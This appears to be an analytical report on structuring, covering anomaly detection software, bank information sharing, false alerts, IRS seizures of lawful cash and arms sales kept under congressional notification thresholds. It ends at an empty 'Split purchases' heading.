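Suppose a friend sends the woman $2,700 of the $3,000 he pays out, and she receives $27,000 in total. The payment is 0.9 of what he sends and 0.1 of what she receives, so its weight is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. She might try to hide the connection by having him pay through a shop that receives $2.7 million. His payment is only 0.001 of the shop's receipts, but it is still 0.9 of what he sends, so it still has a high weight. The software groups closely connected accounts and picks out the groups that look least like the rest. It doesn't need past cases to learn from, and it can put an account in several groups, since a helper may work for several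 launderers.

Their results are more interesting than most because they also used real data from Libra Internet Bank. It covered 385,100 accounts, 600 of them marked as anomalous. When the software flagged the top 1%, or 3,851 accounts, it caught 95.5% of those in the category labelled "reports", compared with 77% and 85% for two earlier methods. But these percentages look like fractions of just 22 accounts, so one account more or less would change the result by almost five percentage points. For the larger category of "alerts", the software caught 79%, slightly fewer than the simpler of the earlier methods. Since only 600 accounts were anomalous, at least 84% of the 3,851 flagged must have been false positives.

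Tariq and colleagues also report cutting investigation time by a factor of up to about six. They calculated this by assuming that an analyst needs one minute per account, not by timing analysts, so the figure measures how much smaller their groups were.

On the IBM data, the software was scored on how much of each laundering scheme it found, with more weight given to accounts that handled more money. It found 71% in a version of the data with a lot of laundering, but only 35% in a version with less. Real banks are probably closer to the second version.

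Researchers use simulated data because banks cannot publish their customers' payments, and because nobody knows which real accounts belong to launderers who were never caught. But in a simulation, the programmer decides what laundering looks like. *Hybrid Data can Enhance the Utility of Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that artificial data does not fully capture the complexity of real transactions. *AMLgentex* (2025), another simulation, shows how much results depend on the patterns chosen. Its models did worse as the test patterns became less like the training patterns, then partly recovered. They recovered because the new patterns began with the same fan-in or fan-out as the old ones, which a truly different laundering pattern would not.

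### What one bank cannot see

All these methods work best on a complete graph of transactions, which no bank has. If the woman's friends use ten banks, each bank sees only one deposit of $2,700 and one transfer to an account at another bank.

Deprez and colleagues measured this blind spot in the IBM simulation. A single bank saw on average only 7% of the network within two steps of its customers, and the researchers' score no longer worked reliably. Pooling the records of the 50 largest simulated banks raised the visible share to 42%, and the score then did about as well as it had on the whole network. Its performance was only modest even there, so pooling records is not enough to make a weak method work well.

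Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets US banks that have registered with FinCEN voluntarily share information with each other about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing. The law protects them from civil liability for doing so. This can help an analyst who already has a suspicion and knows which bank to ask. It helps less against the ten friends, since none of their deposits would make a bank suspicious enough to ask. The objection is that customers never learn about the exchange, so they cannot correct a mistaken suspicion, which may spread from one bank to the next.

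Singapore's central bank launched COSMIC, a platform for sharing customer information, with six large banks in April 2024. The banks share information only about business customers who show several defined warning signs, with a focus on shell companies, trade finance and the financing of weapons proliferation. These limits partly answer the privacy objection, because a bank may not upload every customer's records. But a customer who keeps the warning signs at each bank below the required level stays off the platform, which is a weakness of any threshold.

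Five Dutch banks went much further in 2020, when they set up Transactie Monitoring Nederland to analyse their business customers' payments together, using coded identities instead of names. This could reveal payments from several banks converging on one recipient before any of the banks suspected anyone. It also meant examining the payments of many customers who had done nothing suspicious. When the government proposed a law to allow wider joint monitoring, the Dutch data protection authority warned of mass surveillance by banks. In 2024 the banks decided to wind the project down because the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation left too little room for it.

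That regulation instead provides for information-sharing partnerships from July 2027. Members may exchange information mainly about higher-risk customers, and must first assess the effect on data protection. A bank must also make its own assessment of a customer, and may not drop one solely because of what another member told it. This is a reasonable safeguard against errors that spread from bank to bank. But the partnerships will have trouble detecting the ten friends because, as with section 314(b), somebody has to look risky before the sharing starts.

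The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, has tested ways to analyze transactions across banks while exposing less personal data. Its Aurora project used artificial data to compare this joint analysis with the current approach, in which each bank applies its own rules. BIS reported that, at best, joint analysis detected three times as much complex laundering and reduced false positives by 80%. It also identified legal and data protection obstacles that the experiment did not face because its customers were invented.

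In the next experiment, called Hertha, BIS and the Bank of England looked at the operator of a payment system instead. The operator already processes payments between banks, so it can see networks that cross them without anyone pooling new records, but it knows much less about each customer than the banks do. The test used 1.8 million simulated accounts and 308 million transactions, according to Fintech News. BIS reports that the operator alone found 39% of the illicit accounts and the banks alone found 44%. With the operator's findings, the banks found 12% more accounts than they did alone. That suggests a combined share of about 49%, with roughly half the illicit accounts still undetected.

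The gain was larger where linking matters most. Detection accuracy doubled for some complex schemes involving many accounts at different banks, and BIS's *Project Hertha* gives a 26% improvement for behaviour the software had not seen before. The software also worked far better when it learned from confirmed cases, which counts against methods like that of Tariq and colleagues. But collecting those cases from the banks brings back some of the sharing that the design was meant to avoid. In Finextra's *Bank of England tests AI to spot real time payment fraud*, the Bank called the approach "just one piece of the puzzle" and said the legal and regulatory questions were outside the project's scope.

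Banks could also train a model together while each keeps its own records, a technique known as federated learning. *Federated Layer-Wise Exchange for Cross-Client Money Laundering Pattern Detection* (2026) applies it to schemes that span several institutions, again with simulated data. Tariq and colleagues, two of whom work in the payments and banking industry, think that the encryption methods for sharing data privately are not yet ready for large-scale use, and conclude that researchers should keep improving what a single bank can do.

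### Fewer checks on company owners

A bank can link companies through their beneficial owners, the people who really own or control them. Since 2018, US banks have had to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a company that opens an account, as well as a person who controls it. People can stay under this threshold too. If five friends each own 20% of a company, the bank has to identify only the person who controls it.

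Until FinCEN suspended the requirement on February 13, 2026, a bank had to repeat the check every time the same company opened another account. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), a bank must still do the check when the company opens its first account, when the bank learns something that casts reasonable doubt on the information it has, and when the bank's own procedures for judging risk call for another check.

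In November 2026 FinCEN proposed to make this permanent. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) reports that the rule would also specify what a bank must obtain about each owner, and state that the bank may ask for more if this helps it deal with a risk. An investor newsletter, *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File* (Gayed, 2026), lists the required details as a name, date of birth, address and identifying number, which for Americans would have to be a Social Security number. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

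Gayed also reports FinCEN's estimate that institutions open about 5.46 million company accounts a year, which assumes that each of 14,554 institutions opens 1.5 per business day. FinCEN acknowledged that it had little information to support the figure of 1.5. It also did not know how many of these accounts belong to existing customers, so it is unclear how many checks the proposal would save.

The proposal would affect linking less than it might seem. Someone who sets up five companies to split his cash would still go through five checks, because each company is a new customer. If he gives his real name and Social Security number, the bank can match the five records. The standard list of details would make this easier, since a Social Security number is far better for matching than a name and address.

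The risk is that the information goes out of date. Suppose a man buys a company that has banked at the same place for years, then opens a second account for it. Under the old rule, the bank would have asked who owned the company. Under the new one, it may rely on old records that name the seller. It would then fail to link the company to the buyer's other companies and wrongly link it to the seller's. The bank must check again if it has reason to doubt its records, but an unpublicized sale may not give it a reason to.

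Banks will also have fewer places to look up who owns a company. Newsroom America reported that in August 2026 FinCEN permanently ended a separate requirement for US companies to report their owners to the government, and said it would delete what they had already submitted. Sanneh (2026) noted in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* that the government has stopped collecting most of this information but still expects banks to know it. A bank that relies on common ownership to link companies would be wise to keep asking existing customers about their owners, at least when a company with a lot of cash opens another account.

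## How many innocent people are flagged, and what has it cost them?

Most customers whom a monitoring rule flags for structuring are probably innocent, because structuring is rare and ordinary cash deposits are common, but nobody has measured the exact share. Usually an innocent customer loses nothing and never hears about the alert. But between 2012 and 2014 the IRS seized money from hundreds of account holders, mostly because of the pattern of their deposits or withdrawals, and most of that money came from lawful businesses.

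### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 are structuring. Its rule catches 90% of the structurers and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. The bank gets 900 correct alerts and 19,980 false ones. The rule's precision, meaning the share of its alerts that are correct, is 900 ÷ 20,880, or about 4%.

In general, if p is the share of customers who structure, c the share of structurers the rule catches, and f the share of innocent customers it flags:

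precision = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

The table shows what happens when the bank changes one number at a time.

| Structurers per million customers | Structurers caught | Innocent customers flagged | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 2% | 900 | 19,980 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 2% | 1,000 | 19,980 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.2% | 900 | 1,998 | 31% |
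| 10,000 | 90% | 2% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |

Catching every structurer barely improves precision. Flagging a tenth as many innocent customers improves it far more, but this is difficult because a grocer's deposits can look just like a structurer's. The last row shows the same rule applied to a group in which structuring is ten times as common. A bank can therefore also improve precision by choosing whom to monitor closely.

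An analyst then reviews each alert. If she clears 95% of the innocent customers and flags 90% of the structurers, the bank will report 810 structurers and 999 innocent people, so more than half of its reports will still be about innocent people.

These numbers are only an illustration. No one knows how many bank customers structure, so no bank can calculate its true precision.

### From alerts to SARs to investigations

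Banks can count how many alerts lead to a SAR, but the best figures are rather old. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, published a survey of 19 institutions. They reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. Some also tracked how many of their SARs led law enforcement to contact them, and the median was 4%.

The survey shows that analysts at large banks dismiss most of what their software flags. It doesn't show that 96% of the alerts were false or that 96% of the SARs were useless. Several alerts can concern the same deposits, as with the furniture shop owner, and investigators can read a SAR in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The survey also covered every kind of suspicious activity, not only structuring. The Institute had a reason to publish figures like these, because its members would like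 to file fewer reports.

GAO found that financial institutions listed structuring as a suspected activity more than 900,000 times in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened structuring SARs through FinCEN's portal more than 450,000 times a year from 2019 to 2022. We can't calculate the share of reports they read from these figures, because several investigators may open the same report and some reports are years old. Opening a report also does not show that its subject was guilty.

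A customer can't correct a mistaken SAR, because SARs are secret. The bank may also close her account. In a 2018 study of banks near the Mexican border, the Government Accountability Office found that most had closed some accounts for reasons related to anti-money-laundering rules. These closures may be the largest and least understood harm from false alarms, since nobody publishes a count of the innocent customers affected.

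### 167 million cash reports

A CTR doesn't accuse anyone, so it can't be a false positive in the same sense, but investigators haven't opened most of these reports. Financial institutions filed about 167 million CTRs in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. According to GAO, law enforcement agencies had opened about 9 million of them, or 5.4%, through FinCEN's portal by the end of that period. Older reports had been available longer, but agencies had opened only 7.6% even of those filed in 2014.

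Some agencies also copy the data into their own systems. When GAO combined 2023 data from those systems and the portal, it found that agencies had opened between 3.9 million and 4.2 million of the reports filed since 2014, or less than 3%.

These counts can be too high or too low. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them, and the system would record all of them as accessed. She can also read a report's main details on a page of search results without opening it, which the system does not record. Officials from two agencies that use CTRs heavily told GAO that investigators would normally open a report that mattered, so the true share is probably still small.

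Banks pay to produce these reports. FinCEN estimated in 2020 that a CTR takes about eight minutes, and GAO used that estimate to calculate an average cost of $3.40. Some bank and credit union representatives gave figures between $10 and $81 because they included reviews by managers and compliance staff. The 20.9 million CTRs in 2023 would have cost about $71 million in total at $3.40 each, or $1.7 billion at $81 each.

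Inflation has probably made CTRs more common. If Treasury had adjusted the threshold for inflation, to $72,880 in 2023, financial institutions would have filed at least 90% fewer CTRs in every year since 2014. Raising the threshold to only $20,000 would have reduced the 2023 total by 65%.

### The investigators' case

Investigators mostly want to keep the $10,000 threshold. GAO surveyed all 327 agencies with direct access to currency transaction reports (CTRs), and 60% responded. It estimated that 96% of agencies had used CTRs over the previous three years, 91% considered them important to investigations or prosecutions, and 76% thought a higher threshold would harm their ability to fight crime.

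This is compatible with the low access figures because investigators use CTRs as a searchable archive, entering a suspect's name and opening whatever appears. An archive can be valuable even if nobody reads most of it, as with a telephone directory. But the same argument would justify collecting almost any information about anyone, so we can't use it to decide how much the government should collect.

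The size of the reports that investigators open is stronger evidence for their side. In 2023 agencies opened 3.4% of CTRs for more than $50,000 and 2.2% of smaller ones, not a large difference. Because small reports are so numerous, more than half of those that agencies opened were for $20,000 or less, and a $20,000 threshold would have eliminated all of these. GAO suggested that FinCEN could cut unused reports "without compromising" their usefulness, but the IRS's criminal investigators opposed at least doing so by raising the threshold.

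CTRs can also contain facts that are hard to find elsewhere, such as who brought in a company's cash. Officials argued that the reports work partly by changing what criminals do. A drug dealer who splits his cash to avoid a CTR may be reported in a SAR instead, and a count of opened CTRs leaves out this benefit. Officials at Homeland Security Investigations feared that a higher threshold would make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about the threshold.

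However, 90% of agencies said that without currency transaction reports (CTRs), they could have used suspicious activity reports on matters other than structuring, and 64% said this would have been about as efficient. The IRS's criminal investigators, who track this better than most agencies, traced only about 35 cases a year to CTRs.

Currency transaction reports (CTRs) can also make innocent people look suspicious. Many banks told GAO that some customers who are uncomfortable giving personal details cancel a large transaction or break it up. The bank may then have to report such a customer for structuring, even though she would have deposited the money normally if no CTR were required.

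Exempting more businesses may be a better compromise than simply raising the threshold. Agencies opened only 1.5% of the currency transaction reports involving gas stations and 1.6% of those involving restaurants and bars, compared with 2.3% overall. Officials from the IRS's criminal investigation division, the Secret Service and Homeland Security Investigations supported wider exemptions for cash businesses that banks consider low-risk. The present requirements for exemption are so demanding that large banks generally find it cheaper and safer to file the reports. Launderers might use exempt businesses, but banks would still have to monitor those businesses for suspicious activity.

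### The threshold debate in 2026

Treasury has not yet changed the threshold. In July 2026, lawmakers of both parties pressed FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, to raise it. She replied that the thresholds for SARs and CTRs were "being discussed at the highest levels of Treasury leadership" (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). The House Financial Services Committee (2026) had called them outdated in a letter to her the month before.

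In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that his department was working on increases to reporting thresholds that would depend on how long a bank had known a customer. PYMNTS reported that he wanted to reduce the burden on community banks. This makes sense if structuring is rarer among long-standing customers, because reports about them would then be less likely to be useful. But a launderer could use a business that has banked at the same place for decades. New customers, including young people and recent immigrants, would also face more reports than long-standing customers who deposited the same amounts.

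Two bills would raise the CTR threshold to $30,000. The House bill, H.R. 1799, passed the Financial Services Committee 30 to 24 in January 2026, according to ICBA (2026), a trade group for community banks. Its sponsor, Rep. Loudermilk, said it would reduce the compliance burden by 60% to 80%. GAO's figures suggest that the number of CTRs would fall by 65% to 90%. Banks' costs might fall by less, because they would still need systems to add up cash transactions and identify those they must report.

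The Senate bill, S. 3017, would also raise some of the minimum amounts for suspicious activity reports (SARs), including one from $5,000 to $10,000. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, state associations support bills to raise BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) lists the American Bankers Association and 52 state associations as supporters of both bills. Senator Tim Scott, who introduced S. 3017 with eight colleagues, said the law should "root out financial crimes, not get in the way of everyday Americans", according to American Banker's *Senate Republicans propose raising SAR threshold to $30K*.

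The American Bankers Association supports its case by noting that banks file one CTR a year for every 16 Americans. A busy shop can generate one every business day, so this doesn't mean that one American in 16 is the subject of a report.

Court (2026) went further in testimony to a House hearing in May and proposed ending the aggregation requirement. The woman with $27,000 could then make three deposits of $9,000 on the same day without the bank having to file a CTR. Anthony (2026), testifying for the libertarian Cato Institute, objected to a "complete lack of oversight" of the Bank Secrecy Act. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of reports but would not by itself show whether the remaining ones were worth collecting.

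In March 2025, however, FinCEN ordered money transmitters, check cashers and similar businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the southwest border, in California and Texas, to report cash transactions of $200 or more. Some businesses sued, and federal judges in both states blocked the order for the businesses in those cases. FinCEN raised the threshold to its present level of $1,000 when it renewed the order that September.

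Treasury is trying to find drug cartels' cash, which may well move in small amounts. But many people at these businesses are cashing paychecks or sending wages to relatives, and lowering the threshold from $10,000 to $1,000 captures far more of them. The order also applies only in certain places, so someone who knows about it can avoid it by driving to another county. A man sending $1,500 to his mother would trigger a federal report near the border but not in Chicago.

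In November 2026, FinCEN also dropped proposals to lower the threshold for keeping and passing on details of some cross-border transfers. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* reports that the threshold would have fallen from $3,000 to $250. The proposals, which would have covered cryptocurrency too, were six years old, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

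### Seizures of lawful money

The worst harm to account holders came when the government treated a suspicious pattern as enough reason to take their money. Federal law let it use civil forfeiture, a lawsuit against the property itself, to seize and keep any property involved in structuring. The government did not have to convict the owner, or even bring charges. Agents needed a judge to find probable cause before they could seize the money. If the owner contested the case, the government had to show that the money was more likely than not to have been involved in structuring in order to keep it.

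TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) examined how the IRS's criminal investigators had used this power. TIGTA, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, is the IRS's independent auditor. It randomly sampled 306 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which structuring was the main reason for a civil seizure, then dropped five that did not fit. In the remaining 301, the government had seized $54.2 million.

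In 278 cases, the auditors could determine where the money came from and whether it was connected with other crimes. They found an illegal source or other illegal activity in 26 of these cases and neither in the other 252 (91%), though the IRS did establish tax violations in 21 of those 252. The remaining 231 cases showed no sign of any offence except the alleged structuring. The government kept $17.1 million from these 231 cases, an average of about $74,000 each.

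Most of the owners ran ordinary cash businesses, such as shops, restaurants and gas stations. According to the IRS's manual, the purpose of its forfeiture program was to disrupt criminal enterprises, but the auditors concluded that the agency had not run it that way. The IRS replied, correctly, that the law did not require the money to come from crime.

Agents may have chosen these cases partly because they were easy. Some federal prosecutors' offices encouraged "quick hit" seizures, in which agents identified the pattern, took the money, negotiated a settlement and moved on to other work. Agencies also had a financial incentive, because state and local police who helped with an investigation could receive up to 80% of the proceeds. Of the $57.5 million forfeited in civil structuring cases from 2012 to 2015, other agencies received $25.3 million, nearly all of which went to state and local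 ones. The audit did not show that this money influenced which cases agents chose, but it was a poor incentive to give people deciding whether to seize somebody's savings.

### Were the owners innocent?

The audit behind the 91% figure measured where the money came from, not how many owners had broken the structuring law, so the figure is not an error rate for the seizures. People can break that law with money they earned lawfully. MacPherson's rental income was apparently lawful, and he was still guilty.

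The interviews suggest that many of the owners had structured their transactions. TIGTA obtained interview records in 229 cases. In 141 of these, the owner knew that the bank had to complete some kind of form for cash above $10,000 and admitted deliberately keeping transactions below that amount. In 39, the owner said he wanted to keep his transactions from the government, including one who "wanted to stay off the IRS's radar".

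But an owner can deliberately keep deposits small for another reason. In 54 cases, owners gave explanations that the auditors considered reasonable, such as an insurance policy that limited how much cash they could carry, or withdrawals to buy stock. The auditors found evidence that agents had considered or checked the explanation in only 11 of these cases. Another 30 owners mentioned reasons such as bank fees, personal safety or the nuisance of filling out forms. Keeping deposits small to avoid a fee is innocent, but doing it to avoid the form may be structuring, depending on what the owner knew about the form.

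Some of the patterns also suggested that people were not trying to evade reporting. TIGTA reviewed 235 warrant applications and similar documents, and 29% of them included transactions above $10,000, which someone determined to avoid CTRs would not have made. Like Taylor, the liquor store owner in Buffalo, these people do not seem to have consistently cared whether the bank filed a report.

### Seize first, ask later

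The agents had already taken the owner's money in 210 of the 229 interviews, 128 of which took place on the day of the seizure. In 110 cases, the agents did not mention the seizure until the end, and in another 60 they did not mention it at all. They told only five owners about their rights, such as the right to remain silent. IRS rules required agents to explain these rights in tax investigations but not in structuring cases, even though the government often used the interview to establish what the owner had known and intended.

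The judges who approved the seizures knew little about the owners' reasons. Only six of the 235 documents contained evidence from an interview with the owner before the seizure. The others relied mainly on dates and amounts, though some included a bank employee's recollection that the customer had taken back some cash to avoid a report.

In one case, a store owner with limited English said that agents and police arrived with dogs, blocked the doors and told him loudly to sign a form giving up his money. The IRS denied that he had been in custody. He got all the money back after the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, took his case.

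Few owners went to court. In at least 37 cases, according to the settlement papers, the government offered not to prosecute as part of the deal. An owner who thought he was innocent could reasonably decide to give up $30,000 rather than hire a lawyer and risk prison. Only one of the 301 cases reached a judgment, and the owner won because the government had missed a 90-day deadline.

As a result, owners who admitted structuring could do better than those who denied it. A car dealership that denied it lost all of the money the IRS had seized, about $262,000. In another case at the same IRS field office, there was evidence that a gun dealer had structured $940,000 to avoid an audit. The IRS seized $500,000 from him and returned $450,000. The auditors thought that such outcomes depended less on the facts than on how much risk and legal expense an owner would accept.

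### Carole Hinders and the 2014 policy

The seizures became a public scandal in October 2014, when the *New York Times* reported on Carole Hinders, who had run a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa for nearly 40 years. In 2013 two agents came to her door and told her they had seized almost $33,000 from her bank account. Prosecutors never charged her with a crime.

Hinders told the newspaper that her mother had advised her to keep deposits below $10,000 to save the bank paperwork, and that she didn't think this had anything to do with the IRS. If that was true, she knowingly avoided a form but may not have known that it was a report to the government. Her case would then resemble *Baydoun*, in which the court found no evidence that the customer meant to hide anything from the government. An agent could have asked her about this before taking the money. The government dropped the case in December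 2014 and returned the money.

By then the IRS had announced that from October 17, 2014, it would no longer seize lawfully earned money over structuring alone, unless there were exceptional circumstances and a senior official approved. The Department of Justice adopted a similar policy the following March. The number of IRS investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in 2015. TIGTA still found five cases in 2015 in which it believed the government's actions were inconsistent with the policy.

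The IRS wrote about 1,861 letters to people whose money it had taken since October 2009, inviting them to ask for it back. By the time of the audit, it had received 454 petitions. The auditors argued that the IRS should return the $17.1 million to the 231 owners in their sample without waiting for petitions, because people the government had accused of a felony might be afraid to contact it again. They also noted that letters would not help the owners in nine cases where prosecutors had brought criminal charges for structuring lawful money.

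### The difference between an inquiry and a penalty

Alerts that only start an inquiry can be worthwhile even if most of them are wrong. Suppose the bank with 1,000,000 customers spends 20 minutes on each of its 20,880 alerts, or almost 7,000 hours in total. That is less than eight hours for each structurer the rule catches. The innocent customers lose nothing unless the analyst makes a mistake. If the bank froze every flagged account instead, it would freeze the money of 22 innocent people for each structurer.

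The IRS seizures were more selective than this, because agents studied the patterns and usually had to persuade a judge. But the agents took the money before finding out whether the pattern had a good explanation, although asking would have been easy. Their reason was that a warned owner might move the money. The auditors accepted that this could justify seizing first in some cases. The reason was much less convincing for a family restaurant than for a drug trafficker, and the IRS rarely had evidence that the owner was anything like a trafficker.

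Congress wrote limits on these seizures into law in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize property for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or was structured to conceal another crime. The agency must make a good-faith effort to find and notify the owners within 30 days. If an owner asks for a hearing in the next 30 days, a court must hold one within 30 days of the request. The court must return the money unless it finds probable cause for both the structuring and the connection with another crime.

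This lets the IRS act quickly against someone who might hide criminal money, while giving an innocent owner a chance to answer within a few months. The owner can still lose the use of her money during that time, which could close a small shop. The limits apply only to IRS seizures, and prosecutors can still charge people with structuring lawful money.

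## Have military requests been kept below review thresholds?

Yes, but the evidence of deliberate splitting is much stronger for small purchases than for arms sales. Auditors have caught US military staff splitting purchases to avoid spending limits. The State Department has approved thousands of arms transfers too small to require notice to Congress, some of them while members of Congress were holding up larger sales of similar weapons. Nobody has published proof that officials split a large sale into these smaller transfers.

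### When Congress must hear about an arms sale

The Arms Export Control Act requires the president to notify Congress before completing a large arms sale. This applies both when the US government sells weapons to another government and when a US company sells them under a State Department license. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) lists the amounts at which the duty begins:

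| Buyer | Major defense equipment | Other defense articles and services | Design and construction | Firearms | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO and its members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel, New Zealand | $25 million | $100 million | $300 million | $1 million | 15 days |
| All others | $14 million | $50 million | $200 million | $1 million | 30 days |

Major defense equipment roughly means weapons that cost a lot to develop or produce. The design and construction amounts apply only to government sales, and the firearms amount applies only to company sales. Congress set the $14 million figure in 1981 and has not raised it since.

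*Foreign Military Sales Under Congressional Notification Thresholds* (2024), by the campaign group Women for Weapons Trade Transparency, gives the average price of a Javelin, a portable anti-tank missile, as $200,000. By its calculation, a country in the table's second row could buy 69 missiles without Congress being notified. A 70th would bring the sale to $14 million, the amount at which notification is required.

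Notifying Congress of a sale exposes officials mainly to delay and publicity, because Congress has never blocked a sale by passing a resolution of disapproval. The State Department consults the foreign affairs committees informally for 20 to 40 days before it sends a formal notice, and a member with serious concerns can place a hold on the sale. The department can legally proceed despite a hold, but it generally waits.

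The president can also skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency, as Secretary of State Marco Rubio did for sales to Israel and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. But the president must then send Congress a detailed justification, which attracts attention. A sale below the threshold avoids both the wait and the attention.

### Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

Starting in 2015, a Saudi-led coalition bombed Yemen, partly with American precision-guided munitions, and killed many civilians. Members of Congress responded by placing holds on arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In May 2019 the secretary of state declared an emergency and released 22 transfers worth about $8.1 billion, including 15 that were on hold.

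Congress asked the department's inspector general to investigate, and his staff also looked at transfers too small to need notification. According to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of State's Role in Arms Transfers* (2020), the department had approved 4,221 of these for the two countries since January 2017. Their estimated total value was $11.2 billion, more than that of the emergency package.

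Some of the transfers below the review thresholds contained components of precision-guided munitions. In 2018 and 2019 an under secretary told the secretary of state that the department intended to approve more such transfers, despite the holds on larger transfers of similar items. Senior officials therefore knew what Congress objected to and kept approving it in smaller amounts.

The inspectors concluded that this was legal because the Act requires no notice below the thresholds. The department agreed and replied that it had no practice or precedent of matching its approvals to "informal, non-binding" holds.

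To prove splitting, an investigator would need evidence of a larger sale behind the small ones. A hypothetical example would be a Saudi request for $60 million of missiles that an official turned into five orders of $12 million. The published review describes no such case. The inspectors checked whether the department had followed the rules and did not try to establish why each transfer was the size it was.

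The average transfer was worth about $2.7 million, far below even the lowest threshold for military equipment other than firearms. Someone dividing a large sale would probably choose pieces just under the limit, as the police officer William MacPherson did with his $9,000 deposits. But some sales could still have clustered at $13 million, and the published review does not list individual transfers.

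Whatever the officials intended, the holds were less effective than they looked. A member of Congress achieves little by holding up a large order of bomb components if the buyer can get similar components in small orders.

### More than 100 sales to Israel

In March 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that the United States had approved and delivered more than 100 separate government-to-government arms sales to Israel since the Gaza war began in October 2023. Officials had given members of Congress the figure in a classified briefing. *U.S. floods Israel with arms despite mounting alarm over war's conduct*, The Day's version of the article, reported that the sales included thousands of precision-guided munitions, as well as small-diameter bombs and bunker busters. Each sale fell below the dollar amount that requires notice to Congress. The public had heard about only two other sales, for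 which the administration had declared emergencies.

A State Department spokesman said the administration had followed the procedures Congress set and had "engaged Congress" on arms for Israel more than 200 times since the war began. In *White House downplays reports US has been authorizing major weapons sales*, Magid quoted White House spokesman John Kirby as saying the deliveries came from a sales process "that takes years".

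Kirby's explanation is a good one for any sale agreed before the war, because an official who set the size of an order in 2021 could not have been trying to avoid a debate about Gaza. But a senior State Department official described the 100 sales as a mix of old and new, and declined to give the total number or cost of the arms sent. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many sales were routine supply and how many replaced bombs that Israel had just dropped.

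The number of transfers to Israel is weak evidence of splitting on its own. The State Department approved roughly 100 small transfers a month for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates together, although that count includes company sales and the count for Israel does not. According to NYU, Rep. Kathy Manning told a House hearing that the thresholds may already hide as many as 95% of arms sales. If she is right, most sales fall below a threshold without anyone splitting them.

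Josh Paul, who resigned from the State Department over its Gaza policy, told the *Post* that the arms transfer process "lacks transparency by design". He was in a good position to know because he had been the department's contact for its 2020 reply to the inspector general.

### Adding up within one sale

Officials already add some arms orders together when deciding whether they must notify Congress. *Israel* (2023), a press release from the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, the Pentagon agency that manages government-to-government sales, describes one case. Israel had orders worth $96.51 million, including 4,792 artillery rounds, just below the $100 million threshold. It then asked for fuzes, primers and charges to go with them, worth about $51 million, which would not have required notice by themselves. The additions raised the total to $147.5 million, so the agency had to notify Congress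 of the whole sale, including the part it had already approved.

The next year, another Israeli order that had started below the threshold grew to $583.1 million, according to a notice in the Congressional Record (2024).

The Defense Security Cooperation Agency files each sale as a "case" and counts additions toward the case's total even if the buyer makes them years later. Banks, by contrast, add up cash deposits only within a single business day. Under the agency's manual, several contracts may rely on the same notification to Congress only if their combined quantity and value stay within what Congress saw.

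The weakness is that the Act applies its thresholds to each offer of sale separately. Congress receives notice if a country adds $10 million of missiles to an existing $10 million case, but if the country opens a second $10 million case instead, the Act does not add the two together. A country may have good reasons to open a second case, such as a different budget or delivery date, so the choice does not show an intention to evade.

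The U.S. Code requires regular reports to Congress that include the total value of arms licensed for each country. These would show that a country had bought a great deal in small pieces, but only after the State Department had issued the licenses and a hold could no longer stop them.

### A proposed ban on structuring arms sales

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Foreign Military Sales Reform Act of 2025* (2025), or H.R. 3138, is a bill that would treat splitting an arms sale much as the law treats splitting a cash deposit. It would forbid federal employees to "intentionally or knowingly structure" an arms transfer to get around review thresholds, and would order the State Department's inspector general to report on whether anyone has been doing so. Lawmakers would probably learn more from that report than from anything now public.

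The bill's ban on structuring doesn't define the term or add separate sales together, so investigators would have to prove what an official intended, as prosecutors must in cash cases. A State Department employee who broke the ban would face a $100,000 penalty and a permanent bar from federal jobs, but the bill sets no penalty for Pentagon staff, who manage the government-to-government sales. *Rep. Warren Davidson Introduces the Foreign Military Sales Act of 2025* (Office of Rep. Warren Davidson, 2025), the sponsor's announcement, promised criminal penalties too, but the bill contains none.

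The bill is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 3138 (119th) Bill Overview*. It would also raise the $14 million threshold to $23 million. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 27 to 23 for a different bill that would raise that threshold to $30 million and the $25 million threshold for close allies to $105 million. The Arms Control Association's *House Committee Strengthens AUKUS, Weakens Arms Oversight* reports that this was more than the administration had asked for. In June 2026 Rep. Ryan Zinke filed an amendment proposing thresholds of $30 million and, for most purposes, $55 million (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

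The Stimson Center, a think tank that opposed an earlier bill of this kind, warned that higher thresholds could encourage officials to break up controversial sales. Higher thresholds would make this easier, since hiding an $80 million missile sale would take six pieces under the present $14 million threshold but only three under a $30 million one. However, officials would no longer need to split a $25 million sale to hide it. The larger effect would be that Congress would no longer hear about many sales that nobody had split.

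Women for Weapons Trade Transparency wants to abolish the thresholds. Nobody would then have a reason to split a sale, but the committees would receive roughly 100 more notices a month for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates alone. They might leave most of the notices unread, as investigators do with cash reports.

### Split purchases

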